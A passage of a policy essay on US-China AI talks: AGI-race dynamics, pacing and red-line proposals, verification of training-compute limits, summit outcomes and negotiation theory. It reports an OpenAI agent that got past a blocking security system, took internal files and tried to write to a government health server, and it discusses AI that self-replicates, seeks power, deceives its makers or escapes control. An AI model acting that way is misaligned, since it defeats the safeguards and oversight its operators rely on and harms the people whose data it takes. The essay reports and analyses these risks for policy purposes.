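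Waiting could also be dangerous for the side that is behind, because a war over AGI could start before anyone had built it. The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that a government might attack data centres, by hacking or by force, if it believed its rival was about to reach AGI. That belief could be wrong, because nobody would know exactly how close the rival was. The essay adds that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI using chips made in Taiwan, it might act against the island when it otherwise wouldn't have.

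The same essay supports the objection that talking about AGI speeds up the race. It blames much of the competition on the idea that the first country to reach AGI will gain a lasting strategic advantage. If American diplomats told their Chinese counterparts that superintelligence was close and would decide the balance of power, China's leaders might well order a crash programme.

But the essay disputes the belief that someone can win the race, and it calls for more dialogue because each government may misjudge how far ahead the other is. A briefing on how OpenAI lost control of its own models would suggest that the winner might not control the AI it had built. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, recommends this kind of openness. The Center for American Progress quotes her as saying that one way the United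 States can influence China is "just to honestly show what we're observing" and how the US is responding.

Diplomats couldn't fully separate the two messages. A Chinese safety official might leave that briefing worried about runaway models, while a general who attended might note that American models could break into foreign networks on their own. The objection has some force, but officials in Beijing already know the story about winning because American companies have told it in public for years.

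According to the Cairo Review essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", but in 2025 he firmly supported winning it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that in September 2026 he urged AI companies to slow the improvement of their models.

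### Proposals from a working group to a halt

The Center for American Progress asks for the least. It wanted the American delegation to open the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and take questions from the Chinese side. The Americans would then ask whether China was open to *pacing*, which means slowing the development of the most advanced AI when the danger calls for it. The think tank listed five results to aim for:

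- an emergency line for urgent AI safety concerns
- a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI
- a regular working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
- a joint declaration that both countries should publish their latest research on keeping AI under control
- a statement by Trump and Xi on loss of control.

Neither government would have to slow anything down at this stage. Only the declaration on research would involve either of them giving away something valuable. The think tank argues that publishing could benefit the United States even if China published nothing, because Americans are also safer if Chinese models stay under control. But companies may not want to give away safety research that has commercial value. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, also makes it a better product.

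At a 2024 meeting in Beijing, one of a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Western and Chinese scientists proposed "red lines" for AI development. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* would ban systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. It cites the scientific and government cooperation that helped prevent a nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War.

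Their Venice statement later that year, which appears in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, described how this could work. Developers would have to show their own governments that their systems wouldn't cross the lines. Countries could close their markets to companies that failed to meet global standards, and an international body would coordinate the rules. Participants at a further meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University. IDAIS lists the meeting's subject as misalignment, or AI pursuing goals its makers didn't intend.

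These statements show that leading scientists from both countries can agree on which dangers to fear, and none of the red lines depends on when AGI will arrive. But scientists don't have to give up a profitable model or explain themselves to a defence ministry, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the governments would sign.

The AI Futures Project's plan is far more ambitious. Axios' *First look* quotes its call for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, describes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Under the plan, the two governments take joint control of the supply of AI chips and move them into data centres that each side can audit. Companies keep training new models up to a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, the countries hold the ceiling at about the level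 of the best human experts and use systems at that level to work out how to make stronger ones safe. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, instead of in 2030 as it would have without the deal.

Alexander says the plan can't go much more slowly than this, partly because agreements weaken over time. New START has expired, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted only a few years before the United States left it. A deal that froze AI for fifty years would probably collapse before its main problem was solved.

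MIRI's proposed treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people continued to use existing AI. It would also ban some AI research. Governments would first press violators with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt a dangerous project by other means. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, and propose to build up to it in stages. They would begin with confidence-building measures, so their first steps might resemble the Center for American Progress's list.

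A limit could also freeze one side's lead. MIRI's treaty would let companies keep using today's models but bar them from training better ones. If the best models were American when the limit took effect, China would lose its chance to catch up. Yet Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. A halt would preserve the advantage of having better models but remove much of the advantage of having more chips. Beijing could therefore reasonably object that it would be kept behind, and Washington that it would lose its lead.

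The AI Futures Project would address this by raising the ceiling for both countries together and making the new models available to everyone. Astral Codex Ten suggests that China, which is behind, would welcome an enforced tie. That leaves the United States with more to give up. IFP proposes that the United States first lengthen its lead, through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, to gain time and leverage for managing the risks. China would have good reason to see that as proof that "pacing" is a new name for holding it back. Chinese state television said in a post before the Washington summit that the United States must first show that any rules bind its own companies equally.

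### How inspectors could check a limit on training

Training a model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, called *floating-point operations*, or FLOP. MIRI's treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, according to Scher and colleagues.

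The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in realistic use. A thousand of them would perform 10²⁴ operations in about a month. The proposals concentrate on chips because an inspector who knows how many a company has, and how long it has used them for training, can estimate how large a model it could have trained.

The check would go roughly like this:

1. Governments find the existing chips, using sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers.
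2. Inspectors at the few factories that can make advanced AI chips record where new ones go.
3. Owners move the chips into declared data centres. MIRI's treaty would allow nobody to keep a cluster of more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, anywhere else.
4. Inspectors check whether the chips in those centres are running existing models or training new ones.

In Alexander's account, the AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Most of them are in data centres that are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. The estimate comes from people who want the plan to work, and nobody has tried it. The project calculates that a country hiding the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with those chips.

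At the speed given above, a hidden cluster at the 16-chip limit, using H100s, would need about five years to reach MIRI's upper limit, so a cheat couldn't secretly train a very large model on one cluster. But it would reach the lower limit in 18 days, so someone could easily hide a run that required approval. A government that linked hundreds of hidden clusters could do much more.

The last step is technically the hardest, because the same chips can train a model or run one. Power meters might help. IFP explains that training tends to use more power, in large coordinated peaks, while running a model for customers uses less power, more evenly. A cheat could try to disguise the pattern. Inspectors could also ask the data centre to keep records of its work, then rerun random samples on a computer they trust to check that the results match. If a company hid forbidden training in 1% of its records,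 inspectors who reran 300 samples would miss it only about 5% of the time.

The rerun would have to protect company secrets, such as the contents of a commercial model. An Oxford University study, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), describes a system with special monitoring hardware in each data centre and a separate centre, checked by both countries, where such computations can run privately. The study concludes that governments could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. A United Nations brief (2025) cites as one reason for optimism that computing power is measurable and only a few companies have enough of it.

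The Oxford study rates the prospects much lower for detailed rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices, and predicts severe political obstacles. This favours the AGI agenda, because verification is the military agenda's weakest point. A data centre stays in one place and its electricity use can be measured, while a technician can change a drone's software between two inspections. But this advantage is not yet available, because the monitoring hardware still has to be built and installed, and neither government has let the other's inspectors into its largest data centres.

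An agreement might fail even with good verification. The essay *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, from Algorism, calls the AI Futures Project's plan the best anyone has published but says its weakest part is how people behave. Inspectors can show a president that something suspicious happened in a data centre in Guizhou, but they can't make him act on it if he would rather accept an excuse and keep the deal.

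Progress in AI would also make the limit less effective. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, matching the ability of a model trained at 10²⁴ today would take only about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, close to the level at which monitoring begins. IFP suggests the improvement may now be tenfold or more a year, which would shorten the four years to two. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and eventually they would be inspecting ordinary computers.

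That is why MIRI also wants to restrict research into better methods. Its team thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. This is the most troubling part of the proposal, because governments would have to watch what scientists study, and ideas are much easier to hide than data centres. If AI does more of the research, interviews with scientists will also reveal less.

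### Thresholds that don't depend on a definition of AGI

AGI has no agreed test, so the serious proposals mostly measure something else. MIRI's proposal measures computation, which inspectors can check. But computation is only loosely related to danger, because a large model might be harmless and a small one that used a better method might be dangerous.

A threshold based on what AI can do comes closer to the real concern. A 2025 opinion article in the South China Morning Post proposed a treaty that would restrict development only when models came too close to causing global harm. A network of national AI safety institutes, including China's, would judge when that had happened. Such a treaty would also allow for uncertain forecasts, because it would cost companies little if AGI turned out to be far away.

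IFP proposes a similar "if-then" approach. Governments would decide in advance which results from automated AI research are dangerous enough to require action. If a company got one of those results, governments would encourage it to move people and computing power to safety work or useful applications. IFP's examples are an AI that finds an efficient way to break a major encryption system, one that helps someone design and make a biological weapon cheaply, and one that escapes and causes a certain amount of damage.

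Such thresholds can still lead to arguments. Anthropic's safety policy has one for AI that speeds up AI research. As Cotra explains, the company meets the threshold when overall progress is, or is likely to become, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote the rule, had all the data and gave METR access to much of it. Even so, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. American and Chinese officials would have less data and more reason to suspect each other.

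The red line on self-improvement has the same problem. An AI that redesigns itself overnight without permission would clearly cross it. But if METR is right about Anthropic, AI already does much of the work that speeds up the next model, while people approve the plans. Officials would have to specify how much of that work people must do themselves, and their answer could delay a company by months.

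The two governments don't share a definition of loss of control. The Center for American Progress cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who has found many different Chinese definitions of the term. The Center recommends starting with a narrow definition and widening it later. Officials might begin with a model that copies itself outside its developer's network without permission, since both governments could recognise that as a failure whatever they think about AGI. A rule that applied only after such an escape would come too late for the worst case, so the two governments would then have to agree on what counts as an earlier warning.

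## What Washington and Beijing have sought, and what their talks produced

Neither government has adopted a purely military or purely AGI agenda. Since 2023 their officials have talked about nuclear weapons, misuse, model testing and human control of AI in general, sometimes all at one meeting. They have published little of what they said, and the commitments that appear in both governments' own texts would fit on half a page.

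Days before the Woodside summit in November 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that Biden and Xi were ready to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. They made no such pledge at the summit and agreed only that officials would meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI.

### Geneva, May 2024: two sets of complaints

Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation to Geneva. China sent Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, with officials from several civilian agencies. Beijing had given the subject to the diplomats who manage relations with the United States, rather than to its arms control department.

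Before the meeting, American officials told reporters that their restrictions on technology exports were not negotiable. The Chinese side still protested against them. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. According to CCTV's *World Weekly* (2026), a Chinese state television programme, the officials also discussed AI's technical risks and its global governance, which China wants the United Nations to lead.

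Neither government wants terrorists or criminals to have powerful AI models, so misuse might have been common ground. But the US counted China among those misusing AI, which made the subject an American grievance, as export controls already were for China. The two governments issued separate accounts of the talks and no joint statement.

No second round took place before Biden left office in January 2025, although the two governments still planned one when Jake Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024. They found it easier to cooperate at the UN General Assembly, where each co-sponsored the other's nonbinding resolution on AI in 2024.

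### Lima, November 2024: a sentence both governments published

The United States, Britain and France had already promised that only people would decide to use nuclear weapons. In early May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly asked China and Russia to make the same promise. China didn't do so then, and in July it suspended its nuclear arms control talks with the United States to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. Four months later, in Lima, Xi agreed to the sentence on human control.

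Little is publicly known about how negotiators got from July to November. But China accepted a commitment about nuclear weapons as an AI issue while it was refusing to hold nuclear talks. This fits MacCarthy and Schonander's view that each government would have kept people in charge of nuclear weapons anyway. It also gives some support to Perry World House's hope that AI can reopen a nuclear conversation, though a single-sentence commitment is limited evidence.

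Besides their commitment on nuclear weapons, Biden and Xi agreed to develop military AI in a prudent and responsible way, according to CCTV, and affirmed that the risks of AI systems in general needed attention. Nobody defined "prudent", but both governments published the nuclear commitment in nearly the same words, so neither can easily deny having made it.

The agreement didn't ease the dispute over technology. Sixteen days later, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. China responded the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, Xi named AI among several possible fields of cooperation, but the meeting was mainly about trade.

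### Beijing and New York, 2026: the trade negotiators take over

By the time Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, AI models that could find and exploit software flaws had made both governments more willing to talk. The two presidents agreed to start a dialogue between their governments on AI. According to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026), they discussed guardrails but signed nothing, and four months later the AI chips Washington had licensed for sale to China were still not reaching the country.

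Officials began work on 20 September, when Bessent met He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The next day, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the two sides had kept chip export controls out of that discussion and that Beijing had not immediately said whether it accepted the proposal.

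The Chinese commerce ministry described the meeting as the two countries' first AI dialogue "under the economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to CCTV News' *China and the US held their first dialogue on AI*. It was the eighth round of those consultations, which also covered tariff cuts, new boards for trade and investment, and an extension of an earlier trade arrangement. The ministry's spokesman mentioned AI in one sentence and did not say what the two men had discussed.

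So the subject had moved from the diplomats who met in Geneva to the officials who negotiate tariffs. This has some advantages, since Bessent and He meet often and each has direct access to his president. But neither runs an armed force, and a rule for autonomous drones would need the agreement of people who do. They also handle the trade disputes that the AI discussion is supposed to avoid, so leaving chips off the AI agenda doesn't stop the two men from discussing chips.

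### Washington, September 2026: two announcements that nearly match

At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, by China's account of the talks, Xi told Trump the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Misuse had been an American complaint in Geneva, but Beijing was now presenting its prevention as a shared task.

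The two governments then announced the dialogue and the incident channel in separate texts, both of which appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The texts are almost identical, except that one uses "SI" and the other "AI". In both, the dialogue's purpose is to exchange views on "risks and benefits", a phrase broad enough to cover drones, superintelligence or medical software. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and China's State Council "in November 2026". The word "next" suggests that both governments counted the New York meeting as the first.

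Officials discussed the armed forces separately at the summit. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. That resembles the division of work that Godek and Elmgren proposed, though nobody has said the governments had their proposal in mind.

Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the summit had brought "no specific new AI developments", according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026). It is unclear how quickly the channel opened. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV that, as he understood it, the channel was already working. But in mid-November, EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, reported that no public statement had named who would staff it or explained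 what would follow an alert.

### Shenzhen: Bessent's account and China's

In his CNBC interview on 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described the strongest military commitment attributed to the 2026 talks and called it a major achievement of the trip.

He described the agreement in two ways, one much broader than the other. In the broader version, as AsiaOne reported, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the narrower one, only a "major military operation" requires a human. A supply program that reroutes a fuel convoy, for example, makes a military decision, but nobody would call it a major operation. The report also mentions "other safeguards" but doesn't specify them.

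China's official account doesn't confirm the agreement. In the full Chinese version, Xinhua's *Xi Jinping meets US President Trump* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Xi calls on both countries to communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. It contains nothing about military operations or weapons. Trump wants more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", an American term that Chinese state media used here only to report what he said.

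The account ends with the points both presidents agreed on. They called the meeting positive and constructive and said they would draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", which Xinhua also reported in English. An agreement on military AI would have fitted well there. The list of Chinese officials attending names Cai Qi, Wang Yi, He Lifeng and Huang Kunming, none of whom is a military officer, but it ends with "and others".

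This silence may mean that Xi agreed in conversation to something his officials didn't want to publish before the armed forces had approved the wording. Or Bessent may have turned Xi's general remark about human control into a more specific promise than Xi intended. China hasn't publicly denied Bessent's account, and Xi's wording is broad enough to include it. But no Chinese official is known to have confirmed it, which makes it much weaker than the Lima sentence.

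The table shows which commitments each government has made public.

| Commitment | American source | Chinese source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People control the decision to use nuclear weapons (Lima) | White House account | Official account |
| Develop military AI prudently and responsibly (Lima) | White House account | Official account |
| Hold an AI dialogue and open an incident channel (Washington) | White House fact sheet | State Council announcement |
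| No major military operation without a human involved (Shenzhen) | Bessent's interview | None known |
| AI always stays under human control (Shenzhen) | None known | Xi, in Xinhua's account |

Even if Beijing confirmed Bessent's version, officials would still have to agree on what it covers. A cyberattack on a power grid could be a major operation even without soldiers crossing a border. A warship's automatic defences may have to fire within seconds. A general who approves a campaign at the start may have no role in later strikes.

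### The dialogue session due in November

There is no public evidence that the promised November session took place. On 10 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the two governments had talked "at a technical level" but had nothing to announce. "We've heard their perspective, they've heard ours," he said, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). A week later EconoTimes still described the talks as due. On 24 November an editor's caption in the Chinese magazine Caixin still gave November as the planned date.

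Neither government has published a date, a list of participants or a result for a formal AI session. By contrast, the new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and the Chinese commerce ministry announced it within a week, The Beijing News reported in *Agriculture working group of the China-US Board of Trade to meet soon* (2026). Officials would probably have announced a formal AI session in a similar way.

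The two sides may have met quietly, or the session may have been postponed. The US government may also count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and Phoenix's *US to focus on “super intelligence” with China in Shenzhen* (2026) reported that the Americans would make AI a priority there.

Bessent's plans are the best guide to what the Americans wanted from the session, since no one has described one. In a New York speech on 10 November, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". He also wanted to avoid misunderstandings between the two systems. Testing before release belongs mainly to the frontier agenda, while human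 judgment could concern weapons, civilian systems or both. He didn't mention AGI as a separate topic.

Outside experts were still suggesting topics for the dialogue. In Caixin's *What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed discussing what developers must do before they release a system. The talks would then start with the models that companies are about to sell, rather than with battlefield AI or AGI.

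### What Trump will and won't accept

Trump's main objection is to rules that might slow American companies. After the September summit, he said of regulation of advanced AI that he would "leave it exactly where it is" and cited the Justice Department as the main guardrail, according to Mills. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again asked for human control.

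The administration had taken this line at the UN a year earlier, in September 2025, when Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. This objection apparently did not extend to international weapons verification led by the United States, since Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that his government would lead work on an AI system to verify the Biological Weapons Convention.

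The promises that have come out of the talks are fairly predictable, given that Trump wants to protect the lead of American AI companies. Neither an incident channel nor a promise to involve a person in major military operations requires a company to delay a model, and the United States can discuss testing methods without making tests compulsory. A ceiling on training runs, by contrast, would directly restrict those companies.

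This gives the military agenda a limited practical advantage in Washington. The Pentagon wants AI that acts quickly, and *World Weekly* drew its viewers' attention to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's plan for an "AI-first" military. Trump's officials have offered to involve humans in decisions but left the details open, and they haven't offered to give up any weapon.

### China's complaint about chips

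China wants talks on risk, but it also wants the United States to stop restricting its access to chips. Its officials complained about the restrictions in Geneva, and Chinese media have repeated the complaint since. China Daily's *China-US dialogue and cooperation on AI helps manage risks* (2026), an editorial published a week before the Shenzhen meeting, said Washington was contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while limiting high-tech exports to China. China Economic Net's *Jointly promoting the healthy and orderly development of global AI* (2026) warned that technology and trade barriers raise the cost of innovation for everyone and leave less room for cooperation.

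American officials see export controls as part of their security policy and don't want to trade them for promises about AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the Shenzhen meeting left disagreements over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The Commerce Department's latest restrictions also covered overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

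Despite this complaint, China accepted the Lima sentence while American controls were in force, and the September dialogue after talks that left out chips. Beijing may think it gave up little by taking these steps, but it would be unlikely to think the same of a limit on training.

### Is China racing to AGI?

Americans who oppose restraint often argue that China won't stop. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Its report contained little evidence that the Chinese government was running such a programme.

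The Chinese government's plans mostly concern putting AI to use. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership group, that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. That August the State Council published "AI Plus", a plan to spread AI through industry, science, public services and consumer products. It sets targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years would probably not base its main targets on adoption.

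Bessent told CNBC that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it could buy with a licence, because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. If Beijing believed that the next two years would decide everything, it would have good reason to buy every H200 it could get. Its choice also suggests that it expects a long competition, in which dependence on American suppliers is the bigger danger.

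Some evidence suggests that Chinese officials are interested in AGI. The Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng* in April 2023, and Beijing's city government published measures to promote it the following month. The phrase is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot, so translating it the same way every time could overstate or understate China's ambitions.

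Some leaders of Chinese companies, including Liang at DeepSeek and Tang at Z.ai, have been clearer about pursuing AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the goal was superintelligence. Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, to cloud computing and AI over three years.

American technology companies were spending far more than Chinese ones, but that doesn't prove the Chinese companies lacked ambition. Liang said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Chinese companies have also rented computers abroad, which they would have less reason to do if they had enough chips at home. Export controls may be holding back some Chinese companies that would like to race.

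Some leading Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and the government helps them with research, money and infrastructure, but no public evidence shows a state crash programme with AGI as its goal. Much of the evidence dates from 2025, however, and a secret programme wouldn't appear in a State Council plan. China could change course quickly if its leaders decided that American companies were about to build AGI.

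This weakens the claim that Beijing would reject any limit because it is already racing toward AGI, but it doesn't show that Beijing would accept one. A government interested mainly in using AI in factories and hospitals might see little need to discuss AGI, or it might welcome slowing a race in which it is behind. American officials have no public answer from Beijing to guide them.

### Chinese views of loss of control

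Chinese officials take loss of control seriously, at least in public statements. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an AI safety framework that listed, among future risks, AI that copies itself, seeks power and tries to take control from humans. A second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. In January 2025 the vice premier Ding Xuexiang said of AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos that a driver needs working brakes before pressing the accelerator.

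Leading scientists such as Andrew Yao, who support international red lines, have made the subject respectable in China, and state television has since taken it to a mass audience. In October 2026 CCTV reported on an OpenAI agent that was collecting Australian medical data in June when a security system blocked it. The agent found another way in, took internal files and tried to write to the server of a government health institute. OpenAI noticed only in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

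The programme also covered an American military system that had wrongly identified a merchant ship as carrying nuclear material, leading US forces to prepare to board it. The broadcast thus addressed both agendas. The producers had a political reason to choose these cases, since American organisations were at fault in each. Viewers heard much less about what Chinese models or armed forces might do wrong.

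The Chinese vocabulary also makes official intentions harder to read. *Kekong* ("controllable") can describe an AI that obeys its operators, but in the common phrase *zizhu kekong* it means technology that China controls without relying on foreign suppliers. For a censor, a controllable chatbot might be one that avoids forbidden political topics. An American who hears that China wants controllable AI could therefore imagine an agreement on runaway models when the speaker means chips or censorship.

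Xi's sentence in Shenzhen is clearer because he spoke of AI staying under *human* control, but he attached no test, threshold or limit to that goal. China Economic Net's commentary comes somewhat closer to an agenda. It suggests that the dialogue cover the boundaries of AI's use, the safety and controllability of systems, malicious use and the handling of sudden dangers. That list could easily include both targeting software and an escaped frontier model, and the commentary gives neither priority.

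### American critics of the talks

Some American critics think the talks could go too far, while others think they don't go far enough. R Street is in the first group. It worries about binding limits, so it wants American officials to talk to China without signing anything.

Nothing the two governments have agreed so far limits what an American company may build, so R Street has little reason for alarm. Talks without a signed agreement can also be useful, since each side may learn how the other tests its models. But such talks are not enough for dangers that require both sides to hold back. If American officials learned that a certain kind of training was unsafe, they could warn their Chinese counterparts, but under R Street's approach they couldn't offer to stop it in return for China doing the same.

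Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants real limits. By that standard the talks have achieved almost nothing. McGuire also strongly supports chip export controls. The two positions are compatible in principle, since a government can keep its controls while it negotiates, as the United States did throughout 2024. But China would want something in return for a limit, and it has most often asked for relief from the controls.

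The critics disagree about whether to accept binding limits, which is a separate question from whether to discuss military AI or AGI first. R Street's objection applies equally to a binding rule on autonomous drones and a cap on training, and someone who wants real limits could start with either. The Trump administration has so far stayed closer to R Street's position. It has agreed to talk about almost anything under the heading of "SI", and the only new restraint it has claimed is the one Bessent described on television.

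## How the choice of agenda changes what can be agreed

The topics on an agenda determine what each government can offer the other. In talks confined to nuclear weapons, American officials can't ask for a limit on training frontier models, and Chinese officials can't ask for chips in return. A broader agenda allows such trades, but it also gives each side more ways to block something that both want.

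### Three issues and seven possible deals

Suppose officials are considering a statement on human control of nuclear weapons, a limit on training runs, and a relaxation of American chip controls. The table gives invented scores for what each government would gain or lose from every combination of these measures. Zero means nothing changes, and a government signs only if its total is above zero.

| Deal | United States | China | Would both sign? |
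| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear statement | +2 | +1 | Yes |
| Training limit | +3 | −2 | No |
| Chip relief | −2 | +3 | No |
| Nuclear statement and training limit | +5 | −1 | No |
| Nuclear statement and chip relief | 0 | +4 | No |
| Training limit and chip relief | +1 | +1 | Yes |
| All three | +3 | +2 | Yes |

If the measures are considered one at a time, only the nuclear statement is acceptable to both governments. The United States wants the training limit and China wants the chips, but each of these measures alone leaves the other side worse off. Agreeing to both together leaves each government a point better off.

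If American diplomats added a training limit to the nuclear statement and offered nothing in return, China's total would fall from +1 to −1 and it would sign neither. This is the risk of attaching an AGI measure to a military one that already has support. Chip relief would make the deal acceptable to China again. But if Washington won't offer it and Beijing insists on all three measures or none, the two governments lose even the nuclear statement.

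Beijing would be gambling if it held out for the full package. The package is worth +2 to China and the nuclear statement alone is worth +1, so holding out makes sense only if Beijing thinks Washington is more likely than not to give in.

Washington's refusal makes more sense if China might break its promise. On these scores, the full package is worth more to Washington than the statement alone, but the scores assume that China complies. The United States can't take back chips it has delivered, while a company could secretly break a training limit a year later. If a broken limit is worth nothing to the United States and the chance that China complies is p, the United States gains from trading chips for the limit only if 3p − 2 is above zero, so p has to be more than two thirds. Without inspections, few people in Washington would put p that high.

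### What negotiation theory says about adding issues

*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983), a study of a range of international cases, explains that negotiators choose which issues to discuss and that this choice can decide the outcome. Adding an issue can create or enlarge a *zone of possible agreement*, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. Adding or removing an issue can also shrink or destroy that zone.

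Adding an issue can also let one party gain at another's expense. Suppose the nuclear statement were worth +3 to China instead of +1. The United States could refuse to sign it without the training limit. If China accepted both, it would get +1, which is better than nothing but less than the +3 from the statement alone, while the American total would rise from +2 to +5. The threat works only if China believes that the United States would give up its own +2 from the statement.

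In 1979 the economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett argued that countries link issues as a substitute for payment. If one country gains from a measure and the other loses, the winner could pay the loser, but governments rarely pay each other cash for a security agreement. The winner can instead offer a concession on another issue, which is easier to defend at home.

In 1980, the political scientist Ernst Haas distinguished between issues that negotiators link for leverage and issues that are connected in substance. Chips and training limits are connected in substance, since companies train models on chips, and more chips in China would make a training limit there harder to check. Soybean tariffs have no such connection with AI, so anyone who makes an AI agreement wait for a tariff deal is using the AI agreement as leverage.

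Linkage sometimes worked during the Cold War and sometimes failed. The Soviet Union wanted other countries to accept Europe's postwar borders, and Western governments wanted promises on human rights. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 contained both, and probably neither side would have signed the other's half alone. Linkage failed when the US Congress made normal trade terms for the Soviet Union depend on freer emigration, mainly of Soviet Jews. A few months before Helsinki, Moscow responded by abandoning its 1972 trade agreement with the United States, and emigration kept falling.

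Long agendas are also harder to negotiate. Three measures can be combined into seven possible deals, but ten can be combined into 1,023, and officials in each capital would have to work out which of these they could accept. Sebenius warns that complexity, the time and effort of negotiating, and a lack of information can all offset the advantage of having more possible deals. In 1964, Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, recommended that governments break conflicts into small pieces and settle them separately. The case for starting with one narrow military topic rests on this idea, which applies equally well to one narrow topic in frontier AI.

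### Chips for safety

Trading chip relief for a training limit resembles a real idea called "chips for safety", in which the United States would ease its controls and China would make stronger commitments on AI safety. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, says the idea was rejected in 2024 and should be rejected again. Singer, who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's work on Chinese AI, blames the failure in Geneva on one delegation expecting to discuss extreme risks and the other export controls.

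Many Chinese experts think Washington can't separate AI talks from chip restrictions just by saying so. Sun and Zhang called it contradictory to hold a dialogue while suppressing China's technology sector. They said the restrictions made China much less willing to cooperate on AI, which would mean that chips affect the talks even when nobody mentions them.

American officials see the controls differently. Bessent told CNBC he doubted that the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were ahead, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. In his view, the American lead gives China a reason to talk, so trading that lead away would weaken Washington's position. Other experts quoted in the article fear that tighter controls could antagonise China and endanger the dialogue.

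The events of November support Bessent's position a little, since by his account Xi agreed to the Shenzhen understanding on military AI just after Washington had tightened its chip controls. AsiaOne reported Bessent's claim that competition over AI would not affect that understanding. But a general promise of human involvement, even if Beijing confirmed it, would require China to give up very little. Nobody has seen how Beijing would react if the Americans asked for a major concession in the same week as new chip controls.

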